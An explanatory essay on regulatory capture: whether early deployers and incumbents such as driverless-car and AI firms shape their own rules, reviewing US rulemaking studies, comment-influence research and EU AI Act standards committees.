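# Do early AI deployers get to write the rules that later govern them?

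## What does it mean for a company to write its own rules, and how could anyone tell?

New technologies often reach the public before anyone has written rules for them. Companies ran driverless cars on American streets, and released general-purpose AI models to anyone with a browser, when few binding rules dealt with either. When a government starts writing rules, the companies already operating are the obvious ones to consult, because they have the test data and the engineers, and they know how their products fail. They also have a financial stake in what the rules say. Scholars of regulation have argued for more than fifty years about how often such companies end up setting the rules that bind them.

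An early deployer is a company that puts a technology into public use before specific rules for it exist. An incumbent is a company already established in a market when a rule arrives, whether or not it came first. In American trucking, the truckers were the early deployers, but the railways, as incumbents, got the rule they wanted. According to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), trucks carried about 4 percent of freight between cities by 1930, and the railways turned to state regulation to hold them back. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, where it did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

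If a rule takes long enough to come, an early deployer can become an incumbent, and its interests may change. A firm that wanted no rule in its first year may, ten years later, welcome one that newer rivals cannot afford to comply with.

### Informing, persuading, drafting and capturing

Suppose an agency wants a rule on how a driverless car must behave when it meets a fire engine. A company that hands over its records of such encounters is informing the agency. If it argues that the records justify a generous time limit for pulling over, it is persuading the agency, which can reject the argument. If it sends regulatory text that the agency adopts, it has drafted part of the rule. None of this is by itself regulatory capture, since the company's text might be the best available. Capture means that an industry has steered its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

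Capture can also happen without a company drafting anything, as when it threatens to sue and a regulator who had meant to serve the public backs down. So literally writing your own rules is different from the kind of influence that worries people. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They use the word "capture" only when industry influence has produced a policy outcome against the public interest. They regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since regulators need the expertise.

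Stigler took a much darker view, arguing that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry with enough political power would use the state to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products and fix prices. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not let in one new trunk carrier since it was created in 1938.

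The usual explanation for why a democracy tolerates this is that each company has far more at stake in a rule than each member of the public. The law professor Richard Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, illustrates this with an invented air-quality rule that brings $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and costs ten firms $1 billion. Each person has $10 at stake and would be foolish to spend more than that studying the rule, while each firm has $100 million at stake and can sensibly spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants. As a result, nearly everyone who takes part in the discussion opposes the rule, even though its benefits are three times its costs.

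Stigler's own evidence for his theory was limited. He compared the weight limits that 48 states set for four-wheel trucks in the early 1930s with three features of each state. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer. Haul length mattered because trucks threatened the railways mainly on short hauls. Together the three features accounted for about half of the variation between states. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on railway influence. States with long rail hauls may be thinly populated, so heavy trucks there would endanger fewer people. Legislatures might therefore have chosen the same limits without railway lobbying.

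It is harder to show that a company intended a rule's effects than to show that it gained from them. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) requires evidence of intent, defining capture as a shift away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must do three things: give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move. Evidence of a motive or a benefit is not enough. The book gives the example of an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come round to the railways' view as it aged. The letter proves only that one interested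 observer made a prediction, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof of capture.

This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases, and even there they find intent and action difficult to prove. They accept that their standard may cause scholars to miss some capture, but judge that scholars today more often find capture where there is none. That may be right, but intent tends to be expressed in private meetings and internal emails, so a failure to prove capture is only weak evidence that none took place.

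The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statutes Congress has passed as the measure. That works well enough for drugs or banks, but the statute governing a new technology may predate it, so Congress may have had no intent about it.

There is a serious case that classic capture is rare. Engstrom (2013) argues that political science offers little solid evidence for it, and that broad, unorganised interests often do well while concentrated ones often lose, sometimes spectacularly. Stigler's theory of capture also fits poorly with what happened soon after he published it. Within about a decade, as Carrigan and Coglianese note, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, while new environmental and consumer rules spread over industry's objections.

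### Rules too weak and rules too heavy

Capture comes in two forms. In the form Stigler had in mind, firms obtain heavy rules that shut out rivals. In the other, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or never written. One of their plausible examples involves preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture accounts for much, if not most, of the recent alarm about capture. In discussions of AI, however, most commentators still mean the kind that blocks new entrants, according to Wei and colleagues.

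Dickinson (2026) makes the current case for that fear in *Law Proofing the Future*. The paper argues that laws written early for one particular technology end up entrenching the largest firms, which help to shape them, and that lawmakers should therefore mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm. This argument for restraint across the board assumes that general law copes well enough with new harms.

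A burden on small firms does not by itself show regulatory capture, because a useful safety rule can also have fixed costs, which are harder for small firms to absorb. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that drug-approval requirements and the post-2008 banking reforms both burdened small firms more than large ones, even though such rules may do good on balance.

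A single rule can also both keep out competitors and be too weak to protect the public. For example, a rule might require a company to log a million supervised test miles before it carries passengers. This would add almost no burden for a firm that logged those miles last year, but it would be a major barrier for a start-up. Yet a million miles may be far too few to establish safety. A critic can also fault a company for any request, by treating a request for lighter rules as an attempt to weaken regulation and a request for stricter ones as an attempt to block competitors. Unless the critic says beforehand what a good rule would contain, no request could clear the company.

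### How a US rule gets made, and where companies come in

Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies fill in the details with rules that carry the force of law. In the default procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, considers them and issues a final rule. Companies can try to influence the rule well before the agency publishes the proposal and well after the comments are in.

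The first is the agenda. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists new technologies, accidents, lawsuits, presidential directives and petitions among the things that prompt an agency to act. Anyone may file a petition, including a corporation. A company can press for a new rule or against one. Opposing a rule has become easier under President Trump's "ten-for-one rule" for new regulations, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes in its July 2026 update.

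Next, agency staff talk informally with interested organisations while they work out what to propose. They may also publish an advance notice asking for information. In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency invites interest groups to agree on terms, which it may then use as the basis of its proposal. Companies can therefore lawfully, and literally, help write a rule. Three agencies, covering the environment, workplace safety and consumer finance, must also consult a panel on small businesses before proposing a rule that would heavily affect such firms, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Federal Rulemaking Process and Small Business Consideration* (2024).

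If the draft counts as "significant", the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) then reviews it before publication. A rule is significant if it is likely to have an economic effect of $100 million or more, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues, as a rule on a new technology often will. The agency head formally makes the decision, but agency heads work for the president, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) says this gives OIRA considerable influence. Outsiders can request a meeting with the reviewers. The government's page for one rule that reached OIRA in August 2026, *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review*, has a link for requesting a meeting and another for viewing the meetings on that rule.

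The public first sees a text when the agency publishes the proposal and opens a docket, the public file of the proceeding, usually for 30 to 60 days of comments. Anyone can send a comment letter. The agency has to reason from the record rather than simply count the comments for and against. Courts expect it to answer every significant comment and to issue a final rule that is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, as Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) explains. OIRA reviews a significant rule a second time before the agency issues it.

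After that, opponents can sue. Judges ask whether the agency had authority, acted reasonably, explained itself, and followed the required procedure (Shedd and Cole, 2025, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*). Pierce notes that courts always hear a firm on which a rule imposes costs, but often turn away a person who would have benefited from a rule the agency declined to issue. Congress can also overturn a new rule by joint resolution if the president signs it.

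Under those court doctrines, a final rule that strays far from the proposal may be struck down, so the agency has a strong reason to settle the main questions before it publishes the proposal. In the research Pierce reviews, the stage before the proposal lasts about twice as long as the stage after it, so roughly two-thirds of the time has passed when the docket opens. Before regulators proposed the Volcker rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks, they held about 450 meetings with interested parties, 93.1 percent of them with financial institutions or their representatives. These figures show who had the opportunity to influence the proposal, but not whether they did.

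Agencies can issue guidance documents without public notice and comment, and they can skip that step for a rule when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes a presidential memorandum arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions let agencies repeal certain rules immediately, without public comment.

### Why counting wins misleads

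Take a company that makes 8 requests in its comment letter and sees the agency grant 6. Its success rate is 75 percent, and its government-affairs department will probably say so. Now suppose the agency would have granted 5 of the 6 without ever hearing from the company, because its own engineers had spotted the same problems, or a safety group had asked for the same changes, or its lawyers feared losing in court. The company's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

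(6 − 5) / 8 = 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

The 6 is in the public record, but a researcher has to estimate the 5, for instance from what other parties asked for or what the agency had already planned. Requests also differ in importance. The one that the company really won might be a punctuation change or the main point of its letter. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that generations of research have matched agency decisions with industry wishes, but few studies could rule out other explanations, such as an industry and the public wanting the same thing.

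Comparing a proposed rule with the final one can also understate a company's influence. Suppose an agency's internal draft requires companies to report crashes every month. In the spring, a company's engineers and lawyers meet the agency's staff several times, and the proposal published in the autumn requires one report a year. The company sends a short letter of support, and the final rule matches the proposal word for word. Anyone comparing the two published texts would conclude that the company had no influence, though it cut the required reports from twelve a year to one. If the company had persuaded the agency to drop the idea entirely, there would be no docket to examine.

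There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Any claim that a company wrote its own rule therefore has to face four tests:

1. Did the text move? The comparison should start from the earliest draft anyone can find, since the published proposal may already contain the concession.
2. Towards whom did it move? Other parties may have asked for the same change, and the company may have lost on points that mattered more to it.
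3. Would it have moved anyway?
4. Was the public worse off? The right comparison is with the rule the agency would otherwise have issued. A weakened rule can still be better than none, which is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

A company that passes the first two tests got what it wanted. If it also passes the third, it had influence. Showing capture requires the fourth test as well, plus evidence of intent. Intent is hard to prove even when the company's letters are public, because the people who signed them may sincerely believe that what suits the company also suits everyone else.

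## Do agencies change their rules when companies comment?

Agencies often change a proposed rule after reading the comments, though usually not by much. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. Comments about a rule's legal basis received far more detailed replies than other comments, but rarely led agencies to change the policy.

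It is harder to tell whether companies win more of these changes than other commenters do. Researchers have disagreed about this since the 1990s, partly because they count different things as success and start looking at different points in the rulemaking process.

### Companies against other commenters

Early studies, including Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), found little sign of a business advantage. According to *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), Golden analysed the comments on eight federal rules and found that agencies resisted major changes. When agencies did change something, they tended to side with commenters who supported the proposal over those who criticised it. Eight rules are too few to settle much, and the result is ambiguous because a company that had won its concession before the proposal came out would appear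 in the docket as a supporter.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and reached a very different conclusion. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as business sent a larger share of the comments. But these were low-profile rules, and public-interest groups sent only about 6 percent of the comments, or roughly a hundred letters, so the sample gives little idea of what such groups achieve when they comment in large numbers.

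Wagner and colleagues then studied a complete family of rules, 90 limits on toxic air emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued industry by industry between 1994 and 2009, from coke ovens to boat building. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments and commented on every rule, while public-interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of those changes, 83 percent weakened the rule.

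That last figure is close to industry's share of the comments, so it is roughly what one would expect if EPA had treated every comment alike. The better evidence that EPA favoured industry is that it rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. But there could be other reasons for this gap. Public-interest groups may have asked for bigger changes. Courts are also more likely to object when an agency adds a requirement that nobody had a chance to comment on than when it deletes one.

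The coding was shaky too. EPA seldom said whose comments had led to a change, so the researchers assumed that industry wanted every change that weakened a rule and public-interest groups wanted every change that strengthened one. The student coders often disagreed, and their reliability score fell to 0.36 on changes that favoured public-interest groups, compared with the 0.75 that the researchers consider respectable. The researchers also couldn't tell large changes from small ones.

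### What a citation is worth

An agency publishes each final rule with a non-binding preamble that summarises the main comments and replies to them. Researchers can search the preamble for a commenter's name or wording, and several have used it to measure commenters' success.

*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) is the largest such study. It covers all 264,709 comments on rules that seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It identifies more than 6,000 organisations among the commenters and measures how much of their text reappeared in the preambles. Wealthier organisations commented more often and had more of their text reappear. Organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer.

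Much of the advantage seems to come from the quality of the comments. Companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in their comments, while smaller companies used about 100, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the agency's final document. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of the advantage.

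An agency may repeat a company's words because it accepts the point, or because it wants to explain why it does not. Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) separates the two by tracking changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) reports Love's finding that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they did not change that text in response. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies often cited comments they ended up rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

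Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive in court, while keeping the policy they wanted. Companies may also write their comments with court in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which the enormous comments of organised interests looked like attempts to fill the record with material for later litigation.

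Love's finding seriously weakens any study that treats a citation as a success for the commenter. But about a third of the citations did come with a change, so the finding doesn't show that comments are useless. Some of the other citations may refer to comments that supported the proposal and so asked for no change.

Two studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American capital markets, show how much results can depend on what is measured. Both are described by Carpenter and colleagues. Ban and You (2019) found that the resources an organisation put into lobbying appeared to affect whether the SEC cited it by name. Rashin (2020) examined whether commenters secured policy changes and, across thousands of comments, found no apparent link between their success and their resources.

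Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Comments that Count*, combine the two measures. They studied 25 SEC corporate governance rules, proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023, and more than 6,600 comment letters. For each material change between proposal and final rule, they found the letters the SEC cited when explaining it and used a language model to check whether those letters had asked for a change in that direction. A letter from a public company had 0.354 more net changes in its favour than a letter from an academic, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

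Ninety-six percent of the company letters took management's side, for example by asking for less oversight of executives' decisions, compared with 23 percent of letters from institutional investors. Du and colleagues then looked at share prices in the three days around the final rule. Shares fell by 0.7 percent relative to the market at companies whose letters the SEC had cited in support of a pro-management change. Shares in the other companies that had sent pro-management letters rose by about the same amount. Investors seem to have thought that the changes executives won were bad for their companies.

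This study is among the better evidence that companies' letters change binding rules. Unlike most studies, it also measures harm, though only to shareholders and not to the wider public. It depends on the SEC's own account of why it changed its mind, and an agency that fears a lawsuit has reason to credit the companies most able to bring one. Companies that sent letters may also have held private meetings, which Du and colleagues could not observe.

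Carpenter's team and Du's team disagree about why companies succeed. Carpenter and colleagues think that legal and technical sophistication explains a large share of the wealthy organisations' advantage. Du and colleagues controlled for the length and sophistication of the letters and found that companies still had an advantage. They suspect that the SEC gives weight to who is writing, including whether the writer could afford to sue. Free legal and technical help would narrow the gap for poorer groups if Carpenter and colleagues are right, but it would do much less if companies succeed because they might sue. Libgober and Rashin, whose work Fan and Yao summarise, read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found few that mentioned going to court or to Congress, though a large bank may not need to make that threat openly.

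Agencies sometimes adopt a commenter's wording. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that an agency had changed or added. By the model's classification, the agency adopted the comment's phrasing in 13.8 percent of pairs, met the concern in its own words in 15.8 percent, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4 percent. The remaining pairs only shared a topic. A manual check of a sample confirmed most of the borrowed phrasing and found some that the model had missed, so the true share of borrowed phrasing may be higher. But the pairs included only provisions that had been changed or added, so the rate for whole rules must be lower.

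### Before the docket opens

Companies have more room to influence a rule while the agency is still deciding what to propose. For the air-toxics rules, Wagner and colleagues counted every contact that EPA logged before it published each proposal. These are the averages per rule:

| Who was in contact with EPA | Contacts before the proposal |
|---|---|
| Industry, informal (meetings, calls, letters) | 84 |
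| Industry, through formal information requests | 86 |
| State regulators | 9 |
| Public-interest groups | 0.7 |

Wagner and colleagues write that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public-interest groups. Their averages, 84 contacts for industry and 0.7 for public-interest groups, give a ratio of 120, which is still very large.

About half of these contacts arose from EPA's formal requests for information, and EPA also initiated more than a third of the informal letters. It needed the companies' data because the law required it to base the limits on what the best existing plants achieved. Industry was involved before EPA had written a first draft, so there is no earlier text to measure changes against.

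In an interview from Cary Coglianese's 1994 dissertation, which Wagner and colleagues quote, a corporate official described spending about nine months turning the company's own design and operating practices into a draft regulation with a preamble. The company gave EPA the 300-page document before the agency had really started work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. The research offers no more literal case of a company writing its own rule, but the only evidence of the draft's effect is the word of the official, who led the project.

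Public-interest groups had a large say in when the rules appeared, but much less in what they required. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues think environmental groups brought most or all of those suits. The deadlines may have made EPA more dependent on industry, which could supply data quickly. Environmental groups did better when they challenged the rules in court, winning five of the six cases that reached a judgment. Those rulings suggest that some of the rules were weaker than the law allowed, and that companies could not count on keeping what they had gained.

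Lobbying may also stop a proposal from appearing at all. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* summarises research by Alex Acs and Coglianese, who compared lobbying with rulemaking at 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. A one-standard-deviation rise in business lobbying was associated with a 25 percent fall in the number of rules an agency proposed. Agencies were also more likely to withdraw a proposal when the businesses opposing it were actively lobbying them, and nearly certain to withdraw it when those businesses had spent heavily before it came out.

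Acs and Coglianese argue that lobbying intimidates agencies by showing them who could fight a rule in Congress, the White House or the courts. Their data are correlational, so something else might explain both the lobbying and the lack of rules. But companies presumably lobby hardest when an agency is about to act. That should make lobbying and proposed rules rise together, which would bias the data against their finding.

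Agencies can also write their proposals with the expected comments in mind, a problem that Brian Libgober's *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020) examines. Suppose an agency wants companies to report crashes within ten days. It proposes five days, the companies ask for fifteen, and it settles on ten. Anyone comparing the proposed and final rules would conclude that the companies had doubled the deadline, even though the agency got what it wanted. This kind of comparison can therefore overstate industry's influence when the text changes in its favour, and can miss that influence when the text stays the same.

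It is unclear how often agencies pad their proposals in this way. Wagner and colleagues doubt that EPA could do it reliably, because courts judge each objection separately and give no credit for compromising with industry overall. Du and colleagues found that share prices moved when the SEC retreated, which should not have happened if investors had expected the retreat all along. Both arguments suggest that padding is not routine, but an agency could still slightly pad the clauses it expects companies to attack.

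People also move between agencies and the companies they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on a future employer, and a company that hires a former official learns how the agency thinks. None of the studies described here measures these effects. Wagner and colleagues chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting such inducements, so any imbalance would more likely come from the procedure itself. Du and colleagues mention revolving-door hiring as a possible reason for a company's success. If companies that write good letters also hire former officials, a study of letters will overstate the letters' effect.

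### After the comments close

Outsiders can lobby again when OIRA, a White House office, reviews the final draft of a significant rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on only 126.

Haeder and Yackee used text-comparison software to measure how much each lobbied rule changed between the agency's final draft and publication. The agency had already responded to comments by the final draft, so the comparison isolates changes made during the review. Groups choose which rules to lobby on, and those rules may differ from the rest, so they first modelled that choice and corrected for it. Lobbying was associated with more change. The text was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but they found no such pattern when only public-interest groups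 did.

Earlier researchers found little evidence that lobbying at this stage drove changes. They relied on the White House's record of whether a rule changed, which counts a moved comma the same as a new exemption. Haeder and Yackee's measure is much better, and their results held when they weighted the changes by importance. But the software measures how much of a text changed, not whether it changed in the direction the lobbyists wanted.

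Two rules did change in the direction lobbyists wanted. After drug-industry groups lobbied on a rule affecting inhalers, the final version gave one asthma drug an extra year, and one of the groups had asked for a delay. Groups other than businesses can also win at this stage. A union of judges who hear social security cases lobbied on a rule that would have taken away the judges' control over scheduling hearings, and the mandatory scheme became a three-year pilot.

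EPA revised 70 percent of the air-toxics rules at least once after they were final, and most of those revisions did not go through notice and comment. About 13 percent of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests that they helped industry. But for at least half of the revised rules, Wagner and colleagues found no petition or lawsuit that might have prompted the change, and some revisions probably only corrected technical details.

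### Why the studies disagree

Fan and Yao's work on EPA shows that the apparent effect of comments can depend on whether a researcher compares requirements across rules or within the same rule. They broke the agency's proposals into single requirements, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched 70,075 comments to them. EPA revised 69 percent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the gap shrank to a level that chance could explain. Rules that attract many comments also tend to change more overall, perhaps because they are more controversial or less finished, and a researcher who pools different rules can easily mistake this for the effect of comments.

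EPA also made most of its revisions to requirements that no commenter in the data had mentioned. Commenters addressed 684 of the 12,243 requirements, and EPA revised roughly 6,300. Even if EPA revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed. Fan and Yao suggest that most of these revisions resulted from White House review, second thoughts inside the agency, statutory deadlines and the fear of lawsuits.

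These data are missing the text of many comments, however. More than half of all EPA comments consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations send their letters, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. Where they record that nobody addressed a requirement, a company may well have discussed it in a PDF that their software never read. They also had to guess from each comment's title whether it came from an organisation. Their results are good evidence that agencies don't simply count comments for and against, but weak evidence about companies in particular.

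Estimates of how much a rule changed depend on what counts as a revision. Fan and Yao's software classed 27.4 percent of requirements as substantially modified. When they counted a requirement as preserved only if it stayed in the same numbered section, the figure rose to 61.8 percent, because EPA often renumbers sections. Human readers also found real changes in what companies had to do in text that the software had classed as only lightly edited.

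The choice of which rules to study matters just as much. Yackee and Yackee studied rules that few people outside the affected industries had heard of, where companies probably face the least opposition. The SEC rules in Du and colleagues' sample directly affect the executives whose companies write the letters. Both studies found that business had an advantage, but neither result should be applied to a rule that voters and newspapers are following closely. By contrast, Tran and colleagues note that researchers who use software to analyze very large collections of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. Software that reads thousands of comments on many subjects may be too crude to detect that a company won the one exemption it cared about.

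### What this says about incumbents and first movers

The evidence of an advantage is strongest for large, established companies. They comment more often, and their lawyers and engineers write the letters that agencies find hardest to ignore. Smaller firms in the same industry can lose out as a result. While the Federal Reserve was writing its rule on debit card fees under the Dodd-Frank Act, its officials met individually with several large banks but no small ones, according to Carpenter and colleagues. A small banks' association asked for the card networks to offer separate rates for banks exempt from the rule, and the Federal Reserve did not adopt the idea, though its officials may have had other reasons for turning it down.

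None of these studies records whether a company was first into its market. The air-toxics rules come closest to early deployment, because large plants' toxic emissions were almost unregulated until Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The amended Act required EPA to set limits for existing plants at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. The leading companies' practice therefore became the minimum legal standard without their having to lobby EPA for it.

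A company that already met the standard might have wanted it to be stricter, to burden its rivals. Wagner and colleagues suggest that such a company could sue for tougher limits, but they know of no case of one doing so. They otherwise treat each industry as a single block, so their data cannot show whether leading companies got more of what they wanted than lagging ones.

A first mover might do better or worse than other companies. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. A company that is alone in operating a new technology may be the only one with such data. But a young company may have few lawyers and no record of lobbying, which agencies treat as a sign of strength if Acs and Coglianese are right. A first mover that belongs to one of the world's largest companies has both the data and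 the lobbying resources, so no one could tell from its success which had mattered.

Most of these studies also start from rules that an agency at least proposed, so they miss cases where an early deployer gets several more years without any rule, which may be its most valuable outcome. Acs and Coglianese can detect a shortage of proposals across a whole agency, but not which company benefited from it. To measure the advantage of being first, a researcher would need to record each company's wealth and when it entered the market, then compare companies within the same docket, including dockets that never led to a rule. Driverless cars and AI would be good industries to study this way because their early deployers are easy to identify.

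## Do companies on standards committees get the standards they want?

A company on a standards committee can slow a standard down much more easily than it can dictate what the standard contains, because its rivals sit on the same committee, sometimes alongside officials, unions and consumer groups. Committees should still offer companies their best chance to write their own rules. Their employees write the text themselves, and a government may later give it legal force, whereas a company that comments on a proposed rule has to persuade an agency to change the agency's text.

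### How a private standard becomes law

A technical standard sets out requirements, definitions or test methods, such as how to measure a car's stopping distance. Most standards bodies are private organisations, and nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

In the United States, an agency can make a standard binding by citing its title and edition in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. That edition then binds companies as if the agency had printed it in full. A later edition has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under OMB Circular A-119, the White House's guidance on the Act, such a body should be open, hear appeals and prevent any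 single interest from dominating. NHTSA, the vehicle safety agency, already cites test procedures from SAE International, an engineering society whose committees also work on driverless cars.

An agency normally has to give notice and take public comment before it incorporates a standard into its regulations, so outsiders get a second chance to object. But by then the standard is finished, and Congress has told agencies to prefer standards of this kind.

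In the European Union, a voluntary standard can have legal force. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company's product follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

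The EU's AI Act takes this approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. Companies may show compliance without following the standards, but few will want to. In *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. A company could therefore check its product against a standard its own staff helped write.

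The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after citation. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law.

Some of that content is hardly technical. For example, the AI Act requires companies to reduce risks to people's rights to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. *Standardised bias?* describes the dilemma this creates for standards bodies. They can settle such questions themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or look for a consensus that may not exist.

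### How a committee writes a standard

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee. They draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members.

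For most participants, the time required is a bigger burden than the fee. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and the work goes on for years. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Another expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

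Standards committees work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. It does not require unanimity. A determined member can delay a clause but can't replace it without persuading the others.

Requiring general agreement tends to protect text that is already in the draft. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for hiring software, and one company contributes its in-house policy, which requires a yearly bias test. A union delegate wants a test every month, while a rival company wants one only when the software changes. If neither can win general agreement, the yearly test may well survive because it was in the first draft.

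Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies offer their internal policies, and those who already have a policy "can set the frame". An early deployer is more likely than most to have one. Very few people may do the writing. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

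Standards committees have room for anyone willing to do the work, whoever employs them. James Davenport, an academic at the University of Bath, convenes the JTC 21 working group on data and bias. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he asked for more experts and marked the part on measuring bias "help welcomed".

### What researchers have measured

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe for *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They asked about product standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, in which each country has one member. European companies reported more influence than American companies, even though the United States has the larger economy.

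Büthe and Mattli argue that European companies have more influence than American ones because they get information earlier and speak with a more united voice. A German or French company typically deals with a single national body, which passes on news of proposals and settles a national position. American companies deal with hundreds of competing standards bodies, and often hear of an international proposal only when it is hard to change. In accounting, where the United States has one recognised standard-setter, American companies did not have this disadvantage. That contrast suggests that the way a country organises its standard-setting matters, not just the characteristics of its companies. But the surveys measured how influential companies believed they were, which they may misjudge.

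Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a slowdown in setting internet standards to the conflicts of interest that came with the internet's commercialisation. Between 1993 and 2003, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took longer and longer to agree on them. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how many came from companies. He then compared standards with documents that the task force published only for information, which companies had less reason to fight over. The comparison makes it less likely that a heavier workload or harder technology explains the slowdown.

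Companies can resolve some of these conflicts before the committee meets. In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Aija Leiponen followed companies in 3GPP, the body that writes specifications for mobile-phone networks. Those that also met their peers in outside technical consortia were more successful at contributing changes to the specifications. Companies that join consortia may be more committed or skilled, which would explain part of the result. Still, the result fits Shrishak's description of a large company winning support in several national bodies before an issue reaches the European committee.

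Simcoe and Leiponen both studied standards that make products work together. Each company wants its own technology in such a standard, so rivals have good reason to block one another. Rivalry may do much less to keep a safety standard strict. Two companies that disagree about which test to use may both want a cheap one, and if nobody else is on the committee, no one will argue for a stricter test. So it matters who else sits on the committee writing the AI Act's standards.

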